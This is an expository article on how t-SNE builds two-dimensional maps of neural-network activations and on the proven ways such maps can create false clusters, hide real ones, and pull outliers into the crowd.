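# Pitfalls of t-SNE in interpretability: false clusters, hidden clusters and what a two-dimensional map can show

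## How t-SNE makes a two-dimensional map of activations

t-SNE, short for t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding, is an algorithm that takes points in a space of many dimensions and draws them on a plane, so that points close together in the original space tend to lie close together in the drawing. Van der Maaten and Hinton (2008), in *Visualizing Data using t-SNE*, introduced it and called the drawing a map. Biologists now use it to display thousands of single cells at once. It is also common in interpretability, the field that tries to find out what goes on inside trained neural networks, where Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, already listed it as a popular way to judge by eye what a model has learned.

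The points in an interpretability map represent activations. A language model splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers, and each layer computes a list of numbers for each token. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026), a paper on detecting harmful prompts, keeps one such list per prompt, the 4,096 numbers in LLaMA-3.1-8B's final hidden state at the prompt's last token. These numbers are the coordinates of a single point in a 4,096-dimensional activation space, so a thousand prompts give a thousand points. People can't see a space with that many dimensions, so t-SNE is used to map the points in two.

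### From a coloured map to a claim about the model

The usual argument concerns an attribute of the inputs, such as topic, truth or harmfulness. A researcher collects inputs for which the attribute's value is known, records the model's activations, runs t-SNE on them and colours each point by the attribute's value. If the colours form separate groups, the researcher concludes that the model represents the attribute.

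*Activations as Features* (2025) follows this pattern with student essays. Its maps of activations from Llama-2-7b-chat separate high-scoring essays from low-scoring ones, which the paper takes to indicate "strong discriminative power". *Evaluating Generalization and Representation Stability in Small LMs* (2025) compares maps of three models from the GPT-2 family, coloured by task (judging sentiment, adding numbers or answering questions). The groups overlap in the smallest model and are well separated in the largest, which the paper interprets as representational structure growing with model size. Both papers also report results from probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict an attribute from activations, so neither relies on the maps alone.

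Behind the argument lies a premise that *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) states openly: hidden states often form clusters according to the input features they encode. That may well be true, but it runs from representation to cluster. The argument from a map runs the other way, from cluster to representation, and it begins with a cluster on the plane. (The paper on harmfulness and refusal avoids this last difficulty, since it computes its cluster centres from the hidden states themselves.)

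Colouring the points by class also serves a different purpose in interpretability than it did when Van der Maaten and Hinton tested t-SNE on 6,000 images of handwritten digits. They used the labels only to colour the points, not to place them. Everyone already knew that the ten digits were distinct classes, so their near-perfect separation was evidence that the map was good. In interpretability, researchers don't know whether the classes are distinct and use the map as evidence.

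Four claims are folded into the argument, and each needs support of its own:

1. The map shows separate groups.
2. The groups exist in activation space, with a separation there as well.
3. The groups follow the attribute and not a confound, meaning another property of the inputs, such as wording or length, that varies along with it.
4. The model uses the attribute when it produces its output.

The groups on a t-SNE map may not match those in activation space, because the algorithm can misrepresent the data in two ways. It can produce a false cluster, which is a group on the map with no separated counterpart in activation space, or a hidden cluster, which is a separated group in activation space that the map does not show. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, call these false positives and false negatives, and prove that the strength of a clustering cannot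 always be inferred from a map.

Even a perfectly faithful map would leave open whether clusters reflect the words in the texts or their meaning. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) reports that, in several configurations, a measure of the separation between truthful and hallucinated answers peaked at the first blocks of the network. The paper attributes this to the identity of the tokens, not to truthfulness. *HarmProfile* (2026) maps embeddings (lists of numbers that summarise each text) of harmful texts and finds that most categories of harm form coherent clusters. It takes this to show semantic structure "rather than surface-level lexical overlap". But texts about fraud and texts about hatred differ in vocabulary as well as in meaning, so either difference could produce clusters by category.

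A network can carry information that never affects its behaviour. A map only displays activations and a probe only reads them, so neither can show whether the model uses an attribute. Testing that requires an intervention, which means changing the activations and checking whether the behaviour changes as predicted.

De Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues (2025) note in *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* that people see nearby objects as similar and objects in separate areas as distinct, and that this impression is hard to overcome even when it misleads. *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations* (2025) examines 2,088 sets of hidden states from 11 models but includes no two-dimensional maps of them, on the ground that the standard techniques often distort high-dimensional geometry.

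### Affinities and perplexity

t-SNE first replaces distances with affinities, weights that express how strongly two points count as neighbours. For a point $x_i$ in activation space, the affinity of another point $x_j$ is

$$p_{j|i} = \frac{\exp\left(-\lVert x_i - x_j\rVert^2 / 2\sigma_i^2\right)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp\left(-\lVert x_i - x_k\rVert^2 / 2\sigma_i^2\right)}$$

The numerator is a Gaussian centred on $x_i$, and it falls off so fast with distance that it is almost zero for faraway points. The denominator makes the affinities for each $x_i$ add up to 1, so one can read $p_{j|i}$ as the probability of picking $x_j$ as the neighbour of $x_i$.

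The width $\sigma_i$ carries an index because every point has its own. The user does not set the widths directly. The user sets one number for the whole dataset, the perplexity, and the algorithm searches for the width at each point that produces it:

$$\text{Perp}(P_i) = 2^{H(P_i)}, \qquad H(P_i) = -\sum_j p_{j|i}\log_2 p_{j|i}$$

$H$ is the Shannon entropy, which measures in bits how evenly the affinity is spread. If a point divides its affinity equally among $k$ others, the perplexity is exactly $k$. In general, perplexity is a smooth measure of the effective number of neighbours. *How to Use t-SNE Effectively* (Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson, 2016) describes it more loosely as a guess about how many close neighbours each point has.

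If a point has three others at squared distances 1, 1 and 4, and $2\sigma_i^2 = 1$, the Gaussian weights are $e^{-1}$, $e^{-1}$ and $e^{-4}$, or 0.368, 0.368 and 0.018. Dividing each by their sum gives affinities of about 0.488, 0.488 and 0.024. The entropy is 1.14 bits and the perplexity is $2^{1.14}$, or about 2.2, which reflects two neighbours and a small contribution from the third. A larger width gives the far point relatively more weight. With $2\sigma_i^2 = 4$, the affinities become 0.404, 0.404 and 0.191, and the perplexity rises to about 2.85. As the width grows without limit, all three affinities approach one third and the perplexity approaches 3. Perplexity always rises with the width, so the search has only one width to find for each attainable perplexity.

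Double every distance in the example, so that the squared distances are 4, 4 and 16. To keep the perplexity at 2.2, the algorithm doubles the width, and the affinities stay at 0.488, 0.488 and 0.024. A tight group of points and a spread-out copy of it therefore enter the next stage with the same affinities. Van der Maaten and Hinton chose to adapt the width because the density of real data varies, and no single width would suit every region. As a result, the affinities don't record how dense a region was.

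In practice, most t-SNE programs also discard the affinities between distant points. *Cluster and then Embed* (2025) explains that they keep a number of nearest neighbours equal to three times the perplexity and set $p_{j|i}$ to zero for all other points. Van der Maaten and Hinton give 5 to 50 as the typical range for perplexity, and Böhm, Berens and Kobak (2020), in *Attraction-Repulsion Spectrum in Neighbor Embeddings*, report a default of 30 in most implementations. At that default, each point keeps 90 neighbours, regardless of the size of the dataset. Böhm and colleagues went further and gave equal weight to every pair in which one point is among the other's 15 nearest, and zero to all other pairs. Their map of the handwritten digits barely changed. This suggests that the map depends mostly on which points are neighbours and very little on how near they are.

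The comparison of GPT-2 models mentioned above used a perplexity of 3, which is below the typical range. Wattenberg and colleagues show that low settings can produce clumps even from random noise, so clusters in such a map may not reflect structure in the data.

One step remains before the plane comes in. The affinity of $x_j$ for $x_i$ need not equal that of $x_i$ for $x_j$, since the widths differ, so the algorithm averages the two and divides by the number of points $n$:

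$$p_{ij} = \frac{p_{j|i} + p_{i|j}}{2n}$$

The affinities of all pairs now sum to 1. The averaging also handles outliers. If one width were used for the whole dataset, a point far from all the others would have negligible affinities, and its position on the map would barely affect the result. With averaging, each point's affinities sum to more than $1/2n$, so even a remote point is pulled towards at least one other.

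### From affinities to positions on the plane

The algorithm gives each activation $x_i$ a position $y_i$ on the plane and computes affinities between these positions as well. SNE, an earlier method by Hinton and Roweis, used Gaussian curves for these affinities too, and its maps suffered from what van der Maaten and Hinton call the crowding problem. High-dimensional space has far more room at a moderate distance than the plane. Doubling the radius of a ball in ten dimensions multiplies its volume by 1,024, while doubling the radius of a circle multiplies its area by only 4. A map that shows small distances accurately therefore has to place moderately distant points much too far out. In SNE, each of these points then exerted a slight inward pull, and the great number of these pulls crushed the map together in the middle and closed the gaps between natural clusters.

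t-SNE instead uses Student's t-distribution with one degree of freedom, whose tails are much heavier than a Gaussian's:

$$q_{ij} = \frac{\left(1 + \lVert y_i - y_j\rVert^2\right)^{-1}}{\sum_{k \neq l}\left(1 + \lVert y_k - y_l\rVert^2\right)^{-1}}$$

In the three-neighbour example, the far point is twice as distant as the near ones, and its affinity is about 20 times smaller. To reproduce a ratio of 20 under the formula for $q_{ij}$, the far point must be at least 4.5 times as far out on the map as the near ones, whatever the overall scale. A real map has to fit all its points at once, so it doesn't reproduce any single ratio exactly. The formula stretches moderate distances by design, which creates some of the white space that makes groups on a map look so distinct.

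What remains is to find positions for which the $q_{ij}$ match the $p_{ij}$. The loss, the quantity that the algorithm tries to make small, is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another:

$$C = \sum_{i \neq j} p_{ij}\log\frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}}$$

The loss penalizes separating true neighbours more than placing unrelated points close together. Suppose that in a tiny dataset one pair of true neighbours holds a tenth of all the affinity, but the map sets them apart and gives them only a thousandth, with the other pairs scaled in proportion. The loss is 0.37 (using natural logarithms). If instead the pair holds a thousandth in the data and the map puts the two points close together and gives them a tenth, the loss is 0.10. The difference grows with the size of the mistake. As the map moves the true neighbours farther apart, the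 loss rises without limit, whereas if the map gives an unrelated pair a tenth, the loss cannot exceed about 0.105, however unrelated the two points are. This is because the loss multiplies each logarithm by $p_{ij}$. When $p_{ij}$ is large, a $q_{ij}$ near zero makes the term very large. When $p_{ij}$ is close to zero, the term hardly counts, and bringing the pair together raises the loss only because the $q_{ij}$ must sum to 1, which leaves less weight for the other pairs.

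t-SNE can break up a real group. The loss penalizes placing pairs with high affinity far apart, but with a cut-off at 90 neighbours, most pairs inside a group of several thousand points have an affinity of zero. Only chains of neighbours hold such a group together. The loss is a sum over pairs with no term for clusters, so any groups that appear on the map are a by-product.

To lower the loss the algorithm uses gradient descent: it computes how the loss would change if each point moved slightly, moves every point a small step in the direction that reduces it, and repeats. The gradient for one point is

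$$\frac{\partial C}{\partial y_i} = 4\sum_j \left(p_{ij} - q_{ij}\right)\frac{y_i - y_j}{1 + \lVert y_i - y_j\rVert^2}$$

Van der Maaten and Hinton compare this to a set of springs. Where $p_{ij}$ exceeds $q_{ij}$, the two points are too far apart on the map and the spring pulls them together; where it is smaller, the spring pushes. Böhm and colleagues separate the two effects. Write $w_{ij}$ for $(1 + \lVert y_i - y_j\rVert^2)^{-1}$ and $Z$ for the sum of all the $w_{ij}$, and the gradient becomes

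$$\frac{\partial C}{\partial y_i} = 4\sum_j p_{ij}\,w_{ij}\,(y_i - y_j) \;-\; \frac{4}{Z}\sum_j w_{ij}^2\,(y_i - y_j)$$

Each step moves against the gradient, so the first sum pulls a point towards its neighbours and the second pushes it away from every other point. The data appear only in the attraction sum. *On the Abundance of Critical Points of the t-SNE Energy* (2026) splits the loss in the same way, into an attraction energy and a repulsion energy, after dropping a term that depends only on the data, so moving the points on the plane doesn't change it.

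### Initialisation and early exaggeration

The loss has many local minima, which are arrangements of the points that no small movement improves. Gradient descent stops at whichever one it reaches, so the points' starting positions and early movements affect the finished map.

The starting positions of the points are called the initialisation. The original procedure draws them at random from a narrow Gaussian around the centre of the plane, with a standard deviation of 0.01, so two runs on the same activations can produce different maps. Van der Maaten and Hinton found that the quality of their results varied little from run to run, though Wattenberg and colleagues found datasets for which the maps differed markedly. Newer software often bases the starting positions on the data. For example, openTSNE, the program Böhm and colleagues used, places the points according to PCA (see below) and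 shrinks that layout to a standard deviation of 0.0001. This makes the result repeatable but doesn't guarantee that it is accurate.

t-SNE begins with a phase called early exaggeration, in which it multiplies all the $p_{ij}$ by a constant for a fixed number of steps so that attraction between neighbours far outweighs repulsion. *An Analysis of the t-SNE Algorithm for Data Visualization* (2018) writes the update rule for this phase with $\alpha p_{ij} - q_{ij}$, where $\alpha > 1$, in place of the ordinary $p_{ij} - q_{ij}$. Van der Maaten and Hinton used a factor of 4 for the first 50 of 1,000 steps, but the usual default is now a factor of 12 for 250 steps. *T-SNE Is Not Optimized to Reveal Clusters in Data* (2021) describes how the points gather into tight clumps with a lot of empty space around them. This space lets whole clumps move past one another into a better overall arrangement.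 The factor then returns to 1 and the clumps spread out.

*Some Theoretical Limitations of t-SNE* (2026) points out that early exaggeration does not change the loss function, only which local minimum the algorithm reaches and how fast. However, the broad arrangement of the groups forms while the forces are far from those of the final loss, and later steps may refine that arrangement without ever undoing it.

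### PCA and UMAP

PCA, or principal component analysis, is one of two other methods that often appear beside t-SNE in interpretability papers. It is much older and simpler than t-SNE. It finds the direction in which the data vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to the first, and so on. To make a picture, one projects the points onto the first two directions. De Bodt and colleagues note that PCA preserves the most variance of any linear mapping to a given number of dimensions. It has an exact solution, with no random start and no perplexity. The projection can shorten distances but never lengthen them, so a gap between two groups on a PCA plot, in the units of the original data, corresponds to a gap at least as wide in activation space. But groups that differ only in a direction of small variance will overlap in the plot, even if they are separate in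 activation space. PCA also serves as a first step for t-SNE. Van der Maaten and Hinton used it to reduce all their data to 30 dimensions before computing any affinities, so their maps could not show differences along the directions PCA had removed.

UMAP is closely related to t-SNE. McInnes, Healy and Melville derive it from topology in *UMAP* (2018), but the procedure is similar. It connects each point to its nearest neighbours, using a separate distance scale for each point, and merges these local graphs into one weighted graph. It then arranges the points on the plane so that a similar graph built there matches the first as closely as possible. Its loss is a cross-entropy in which the weights do not have to sum to 1. By default, UMAP starts from a layout computed from the neighbour graph, whereas t-SNE started from a random layout, at least when *Statistical embedding* (2021) compared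 the two.

Böhm and colleagues traced most of the visible difference between t-SNE and UMAP maps to a shortcut in UMAP's optimisation. For each attractive force it applies to a point, UMAP applies only a few repulsive forces from randomly chosen points, five by default, which greatly weakens repulsion. On the handwritten digits, UMAP's map resembled a t-SNE map made with an exaggeration of about 4 kept until the end of the run. Its clusters were smaller and denser than in a standard t-SNE map, with more white space between them. Showing the same groups in a t-SNE map and a UMAP map does not confirm them by two independent methods, because both maps are built from lists of nearest neighbours and use much the same attractive and repulsive forces.

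## What has been proved about clusters in t-SNE maps

Most theorems about t-SNE assume that the data fall into clusters and prove that, under certain conditions, those clusters appear on the map. An interpretability researcher has to make the opposite inference, from clusters on the map to clusters in activation space. Bergam and colleagues proved that this inference can fail, at least if a cluster means a group with a wide gap around it.

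### Separated clusters in the data appear on the map

Linderman and Steinerberger (2017), in *Clustering with t-SNE, Provably*, analysed the early exaggeration phase, in which a factor $\alpha$ multiplies the attraction. They take the affinities as given and do not ask what distances produced them. In their definition, any two points $x_i$ and $x_j$ of a cluster must have an affinity of at least

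$$p_{ij} \ge \frac{1}{10\,n\,m}$$

where $n$ is the number of points in the dataset and $m$ the number in the cluster. If every point divided its affinity equally among the members of its own cluster, each pair would have an affinity of about $1/nm$, so the condition requires a tenth of that. They also assume that the points start in a small square around the centre of the plane, and that $\alpha$ and the step size $h$ suit each other: their product, multiplied by a point's total affinity to its own cluster, must lie between 0.01 and 0.9.

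Under these assumptions, each cluster contracts exponentially fast on the map until its diameter is at most

$$c\,h\left(\alpha\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{other clusters}} p_{ij} + \frac{1}{n}\right)$$

for some constant $c$. The sum is the affinity that leaks out of the cluster, so the less a point has to do with other clusters, the tighter its own clump becomes.

Nothing in this theorem keeps the clumps apart. Two clusters could contract onto the same spot, and although Linderman and Steinerberger consider that extremely unlikely from a random start, they do not prove it. Arora, Hu and Kothari do, in *An Analysis of the t-SNE Algorithm for Data Visualization*. They follow the centre of each cluster through the updates and show that the centres stay a minimum distance apart. For this they need conditions on the distances in the data:

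- Each cluster has a typical squared distance $b$. No two of its points have a squared distance below $b/(1+\gamma)$, and every point has at least 51% of its cluster within $b$.
- Points from different clusters have a squared distance of at least $(1+\gamma\log n)$ times the larger of the two clusters' values of $b$.
- No cluster has fewer than a tenth of the average number of points.

The number $\gamma$ measures how much the distances inside a cluster vary. With $\gamma = 0.1$ and 10,000 points, the factor in the middle condition is about 1.9, so points in different clusters must be at least about 1.4 times as far apart as points within a cluster typically are. If the data meet the conditions, with probability at least 0.99 over the random start, t-SNE produces a layout in which any two points of a cluster are at most half as far from each other as from any point outside it.

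Samples from several round Gaussian distributions meet the conditions if the centres are far enough apart. The required distance between centres grows only as $d^{1/4}$ in $d$ dimensions, up to logarithmic factors, while the distance of a typical sample from its own centre grows as $d^{1/2}$. For 4,096 dimensions the two powers are 8 and 64, although the omitted constants and logarithms could easily cancel the difference at that size. Arora and his co-authors also found a case outside their conditions in which t-SNE partly succeeds. For two Gaussians with the same centre, one between 1.5 and 10 times as wide as the other, they prove that almost all of the inner one forms a visible cluster, but they prove nothing about the outer one.

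Linderman and Steinerberger observed that strongly exaggerated t-SNE behaves like spectral clustering, an older method that groups points by the leading eigenvectors of a matrix of affinities. According to *Some Theoretical Limitations of t-SNE*, Cai and Ma later proved this. Because of this similarity, finding the same clusters with both methods may not count as independent confirmation, as Linderman and Steinerberger point out.

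The proofs assume settings that few people use. Arora's theorem needs an $\alpha$ well above $k^2\sqrt{n}\log n$ for $k$ clusters, which is about 3,700 for two clusters and 10,000 points, while the default is 12. It also sets the width at each point using the distance to the nearest neighbour instead of a perplexity. Linderman and Steinerberger's theorem allows the default $\alpha$ and step size up to roughly 20,000 points, but it requires a positive affinity for every pair in a cluster, and at the default perplexity most pairs in a large cluster have zero affinity. Arora and colleagues remark that a sensible perplexity is roughly the expected cluster size, which in interpretability would often mean hundreds or thousands.

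Both theorems also cover only the layout at the end of early exaggeration, whereas a published map comes from the full run. For 10,000 handwritten digits, Linderman and Steinerberger found that early exaggeration did essentially all the clustering and that later steps only rearranged the clusters. *Some Theoretical Limitations of t-SNE* reports experiments on points from a high-dimensional sphere in which the layout after early exaggeration differed significantly from the finished map. The guarantees probably carry over to finished maps when the clusters are as distinct as digits, but nobody has proved it. *T-SNE Is Not Optimized to Reveal Clusters in Data* describes real datasets that violate Arora's conditions and whose clusters t-SNE fails to show.

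Even a perfect guarantee of this kind would show only that if the data have clusters, so does the map, and not the converse. Linderman and Steinerberger also write that if clustered data give $k$ clusters on the map, then the data contain exactly $k$ clusters, but this assumes that the data are clustered. Their theorem depends on the data only through the affinities, so it also holds for any other dataset with the same affinities, however different its distances.

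### Adding a constant to every squared distance

Doubling every distance doesn't change the affinities, because the widths double too. Adding the same constant to every squared distance doesn't change them either. Bergam and colleagues build their results on this less obvious fact, which Lee and Verleysen had also investigated in 2011.

Add $C$ to each squared distance and keep the width $\sigma_i$. Every Gaussian weight then acquires the same factor, which cancels:

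$$\frac{e^{-(\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert^2+C)/2\sigma_i^2}}{\sum_{k\neq i}e^{-(\lVert x_i-x_k\rVert^2+C)/2\sigma_i^2}}
=\frac{e^{-C/2\sigma_i^2}\,e^{-\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert^2/2\sigma_i^2}}{e^{-C/2\sigma_i^2}\sum_{k\neq i}e^{-\lVert x_i-x_k\rVert^2/2\sigma_i^2}}
=p_{j|i}$$

Since the affinities are the same, so is the perplexity, and the search settles on the same width as before.

The point with three neighbours at squared distances 1, 1 and 4, with $2\sigma_i^2 = 1$, had affinities of 0.488, 0.488 and 0.024. Adding 100 to each squared distance gives 101, 101 and 104. The Gaussian weights become minute, but each near point still weighs $e^3$, or about 20, times as much as the far one, so the affinities do not change. The distances themselves are now about 10.05 and 10.20, so the farthest neighbour is only 1.015 times as far away as the nearest, when before it was twice as far.

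Given enough dimensions, there is always a set of points with the new distances. Suppose each point is given an extra axis of its own, at right angles to all the other axes, and is moved a distance of $\sqrt{C/2}$ along it. The squared distance between any two points then grows by $C$, with $C/2$ coming from each point. Since $n$ points never span more than $n-1$ dimensions, $n-1$ dimensions are enough.

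t-SNE uses the data only to compute the affinities. The original and shifted points therefore have the same loss and gradient at every layout, so from the same starting positions the algorithm produces the same map, apart from rounding errors.

### One map for clusters of any strength

To say what the map loses, Bergam and colleagues need a measure of how strongly a dataset clusters. Their main one is the silhouette score. For each point, let $a$ be the average distance to the other members of its own cluster and $b$ the average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. The point's score is

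$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

and the dataset's score is the average over all points. A score near 1 means compact clusters far apart, a score near 0 means hardly any separation, and a negative score means that the clusters overlap.

Suppose that half the points of a dataset lie at one location and the other half at another, one unit away. Then $a = 0$, $b = 1$ and the score is a perfect 1. Adding 100 to every squared distance puts points in the same cluster 10 apart and points in different clusters about 10.05 apart. This lowers the score to about 0.005 but does not change the t-SNE map.

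Bergam and colleagues prove that for any dataset with a positive silhouette score, and any factor between 0 and 1, there is another dataset whose score is that fraction of the original and which has the same stationary layouts at every perplexity. A stationary layout is one where the gradient is zero, so gradient descent stops there. They also show that datasets made of two equal clusters can have any silhouette score between 0 and 1 and still share a single map, on which the score is exactly 1. This map brings the loss down to zero, so no layout could do better. The same holds for two other standard measures of cluster strength, the Calinski-Harabasz index and the Dunn index.

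They call the weaker dataset an impostor, and the recipe for making one is short:

1. Compute the squared distances between all pairs of points.
2. Shrink them so that the largest equals a small number $\epsilon$.
3. Add 1 to each.
4. Find points with these distances, using classical multidimensional scaling, a standard method for turning a table of distances into coordinates.

All the squared distances now lie between 1 and $1+\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 0.01$, the most distant pair is at most half a percent farther apart than the closest.

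Bergam and colleagues applied the recipe to a well-known dataset of gene activity in 2,638 blood cells, with 50 numbers for each cell. The t-SNE map of the impostor dataset was hard to tell from the map of the real cells, although a plot of all the distances showed much weaker clusters in the impostor. UMAP, which doesn't have the exact invariance, also produced much the same clusters for both datasets, but in different positions.

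The impostor keeps the rank order of all distances. If cell A is nearer to B than to C in the real data, it is also nearer to B in the impostor, but by a very small margin. Each cell therefore has the same nearest neighbours, and a method that uses only neighbours would find the same groups. A map cannot show how wide the gap between two groups is relative to the distances inside them, but it may still show correctly which points are neighbours.

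In a high-dimensional space, the impostor's clusters may not deserve to be called false, because random noise has almost the same effect as an added constant. Suppose every coordinate of a 4,096-dimensional activation carries independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. The noise adds $2 \times 4096 \times 0.0025$, or about 20.5, to every squared distance, give or take roughly 0.5. Squared distances of 1 and 4 become about 21.5 and 24.5, and the ratio between the distances falls from 2 to 1.07. The silhouette score drops, but the groups that existed before the noise are still there. In t-SNE the 20.5 cancels and only the variation remains, so the map can show the groups when raw distances barely do. Bergam and colleagues acknowledge this benefit and illustrate it with samples from two Gaussians in 250 to 4,000 dimensions. As the dimension rises, the distances become nearly equal,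 but the map still shows the two real clusters. A low silhouette score therefore doesn't show that a cluster on a map is false, although it does show that no wide gap surrounds the cluster in the original space.

Many researchers run PCA before t-SNE, as van der Maaten and Hinton did, and this breaks the exact invariance. The added constant increases the variance equally along every direction that the points span. PCA keeps a few dozen of these directions and discards the rest, along with most of the constant. What remains of the constant makes the variances along the kept directions more equal, so the affinities change. Bergam and colleagues sampled 1,000 points in 100 dimensions from two Gaussians, made impostors of various strengths from them, and applied PCA before t-SNE. The maps were no longer identical, but datasets with very different silhouette scores still gave similar maps, so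 PCA offers only partial protection.

A bigger limitation is that these proofs show only that misleading datasets exist and how to build them, not how often a model's activations resemble one. In their abstract in the proceedings of ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, Bergam and colleagues write that the strength of a clustering "cannot be reliably inferred" from a map, which sounds like a statement about frequency. The wording in their full paper, "cannot always be inferred", fits the theorems better. Still, a researcher can't rule out a misleading dataset from the map alone, but can compute the distances directly if the activations are available.

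### When all distances are nearly equal

If the squared distances in a dataset can all be squeezed towards 1 without changing the map, then every map that t-SNE can produce also comes from a dataset in which all points are almost equally far apart. Exactly equidistant points are the vertices of a regular simplex, such as an equilateral triangle. Bergam and colleagues conclude that any two t-SNE maps with the same number of points can be produced from two datasets whose corresponding squared distances differ by an arbitrarily small percentage.

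They demonstrated this with a regular simplex of 200 points. Deliberately chosen changes of no more than 1% to the distances produced strikingly different maps. Such small changes matter because the perplexity search has to find a few close neighbours for every point, even where no point is much closer than another. It therefore narrows the Gaussian until small differences in distance produce large differences in affinity. When $2\sigma_i^2 = 0.005$, a neighbour at squared distance 0.99 gets about 55 times the affinity of one at 1.01.

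This result matters in practice only if some real data come close to a simplex. Bergam and colleagues argue that many high-dimensional datasets do, because distances between random points tend to become equal in many dimensions. They also found that adding a single point to such data can wipe out the clusters on the map. Activations are not random points, however, and may vary mostly along a modest number of directions, which would keep the distances between them unequal. If those distances vary widely, the activations are not near a simplex, and the result about small changes does not directly apply to them.

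*Some Theoretical Limitations of t-SNE* reaches an apparently opposite conclusion about nearly equidistant data, which is that the best possible map is a single dot. If the points are exactly equidistant, all their affinities are equal, and the loss is zero only if the affinities on the map are equal too. No more than three separate points can be equidistant on a plane, so a map of a larger dataset has zero loss only if every point is in the same place. The paper extends the argument to random points on a high-dimensional sphere. With high probability, the layout with the lowest loss has nearly all of them inside a tiny disc, and most points in the disc have a close neighbour that was far away in the data.

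The theorem about the sphere assumes one fixed width for every point, which accounts for the difference. Without a perplexity search to magnify them, small differences between distances stay small and the affinities remain nearly uniform. The theorem also concerns the lowest possible loss, which gradient descent need not reach. To compare their result with the guarantees, Li and Mossel removed a thin band around the equator of the sphere, leaving two separate caps. The collapse theorem still applies to the caps, and a heuristic argument suggests that Arora's guarantee does too. Their experiments mostly suggested that both can hold at once, with a very small map that separates the two caps at that scale but has little accuracy inside each.

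One dataset can also have many different maps. *On the Abundance of Critical Points of the t-SNE Energy* considers data that look the same after any rotation about their centre. Suppose that, in the starting layout, turning the data by a fifth of a full turn corresponds to turning the plane by two fifths. Gradient descent preserves this correspondence at every step, so the layout it approaches has it too. Other pairs of rotations lead to other layouts, and infinitely many of these cannot be turned or reflected into one another. Some contain clusters that the data do not have. The final result depends on two stated conjectures, one of which is that the points do not drift apart without limit. The argument also does not prove that these layouts are minima. Some may be unstable equilibria that an ordinary run would never settle on.

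The same paper reproduces a simple case in which ordinary runs do end badly. At a perplexity of 5, t-SNE broke a straight line of 2,000 points into many pieces, whether the run started from random positions or from PCA. The random start kept the order of the pieces less well, yet its loss was slightly lower (−5.482 against −5.476, leaving out the part that depends only on the data). People often choose the map with the lowest loss from several runs, but here that would have been the less faithful map.

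### Outliers move into the crowd

Interpretability researchers sometimes look for outliers, such as a few prompts that a model handles in an unusual way. A theorem that holds for all data shows that t-SNE is a poor choice for finding them.

Bergam and colleagues measure how extreme an outlier is by the widest empty strip that separates it from all the other points. They divide the width of the strip by the diameter of the rest of the dataset, or by 1 if the diameter is smaller than that. A point with an outlier number of 10 is separated from the others by a gap ten times as wide as their whole spread. The theorem is that on any stationary t-SNE map, whatever the data and the perplexity, the outlier number is at most 3.266 plus a term that vanishes as the number of points grows. (A sentence in the body of the paper gives roughly 3.6, and Bergam and colleagues round the bound up to 4 in their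 conference slides. The proof supports 3.266.)

A layout with a very distant outlier is never stationary, because t-SNE computes affinities differently in the data and on the map. In the data, the averaging step gives even the remotest point a total affinity of more than $1/2n$. On the map, affinity depends on actual distance, so a point far from the others has almost none. If a point is too far out, its affinities in the data exceed those on the map, so attraction outweighs repulsion and the gradient pulls it back in.

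In practice the effect is much stronger than the bound. Bergam and colleagues seldom saw a t-SNE map with an outlier number above 0.2, and sometimes the outlier lay in the middle of the other points. In one demonstration, they took a sample of 5,050 transactions, including 50 frauds, from a public dataset of 284,807 financial transactions, 492 of them fraudulent. Each transaction was described by 30 numbers. In the original space, a flat boundary could separate every fraud from the legitimate transactions. PCA kept most of the frauds apart, but t-SNE mixed them in with the rest.

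They obtained a similar result with embeddings of 2,225 BBC news articles from RoBERTa, a language model. Adding 1,100 distant outliers left the five topic clusters on the t-SNE map intact, so the clusters gave no sign that the outliers were there. This is convenient for somebody interested only in the topics, but PCA or the distances between the embeddings are better for finding out whether the data contain anything else.

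### Neighbourhoods that do not fit on a plane

Some of these failures come from choices in the design of t-SNE, and another algorithm might avoid them. In *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization*, Snoeck, Bergam and Verma (2026) study which failures no algorithm can avoid. They describe a dataset by its neighbour graph, in which a line joins two points if they are neighbours. A map preserves the graph if, for some threshold distance $r$, all neighbours are closer than $r$ and all other pairs are at least $\alpha r$ apart. (This $\alpha$ is unrelated to early exaggeration.) If $\alpha$ is 1 or more, one can read the neighbours off the map without error. If it is less than 1, some pairs that are not neighbours may look like neighbours. Distances beyond the threshold don't matter, so this requirement is far weaker than preserving every distance.

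It is still too much for a space with a fixed number of dimensions. For all but a vanishing fraction of the possible graphs on $n$ points, the dimension has to grow at least in proportion to $\log n$. The difficulty is packing. In a star, one central point is a neighbour of all the others, which are not neighbours of each other. The outer points must all be close to the centre but at some distance from one another, and a small disc has room for only a few such points. Requiring every point to have the same small number of neighbours, which is closer to what t-SNE works with, barely helps, because most such graphs still need a dimension of order $\log n/\log\log n$.

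These are statements about growth, and the numbers are less dramatic for datasets of ordinary size. The explicit bound for graphs in general is

$$\text{dimension} \ge \frac{\log n - 2\log 2}{2\log(8/\alpha)}$$

Dimension here means doubling dimension, which depends on how many balls of half the radius it takes to cover a ball. A plane has a doubling dimension of 3. For 10,000 points and $\alpha = 1$, the right-hand side is only 1.9, and the bound rules out a perfect map on the plane only above about a million points. But this bound covers very general spaces, including non-Euclidean ones. For Euclidean space and $\alpha = 1$, there is a much stronger proven bound of $n/15 - 1/4$ for nearly all graphs. A thousand points then need a dimension of at least 66, far more than a flat map has.

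The result about "nearly all graphs" is weaker than it sounds because it gives every possible pattern of neighbours the same weight. A typical pattern is random, with half of all pairs being neighbours, and activations from a trained network are unlikely to look like that. For sparse graphs in which every point has $k$ neighbours, the number of Euclidean dimensions needed drops to at most the order of $k^2\log n$. Some patterns, such as a ring or a collection of separate groups in which all points are neighbours of one another, fit in very few dimensions.

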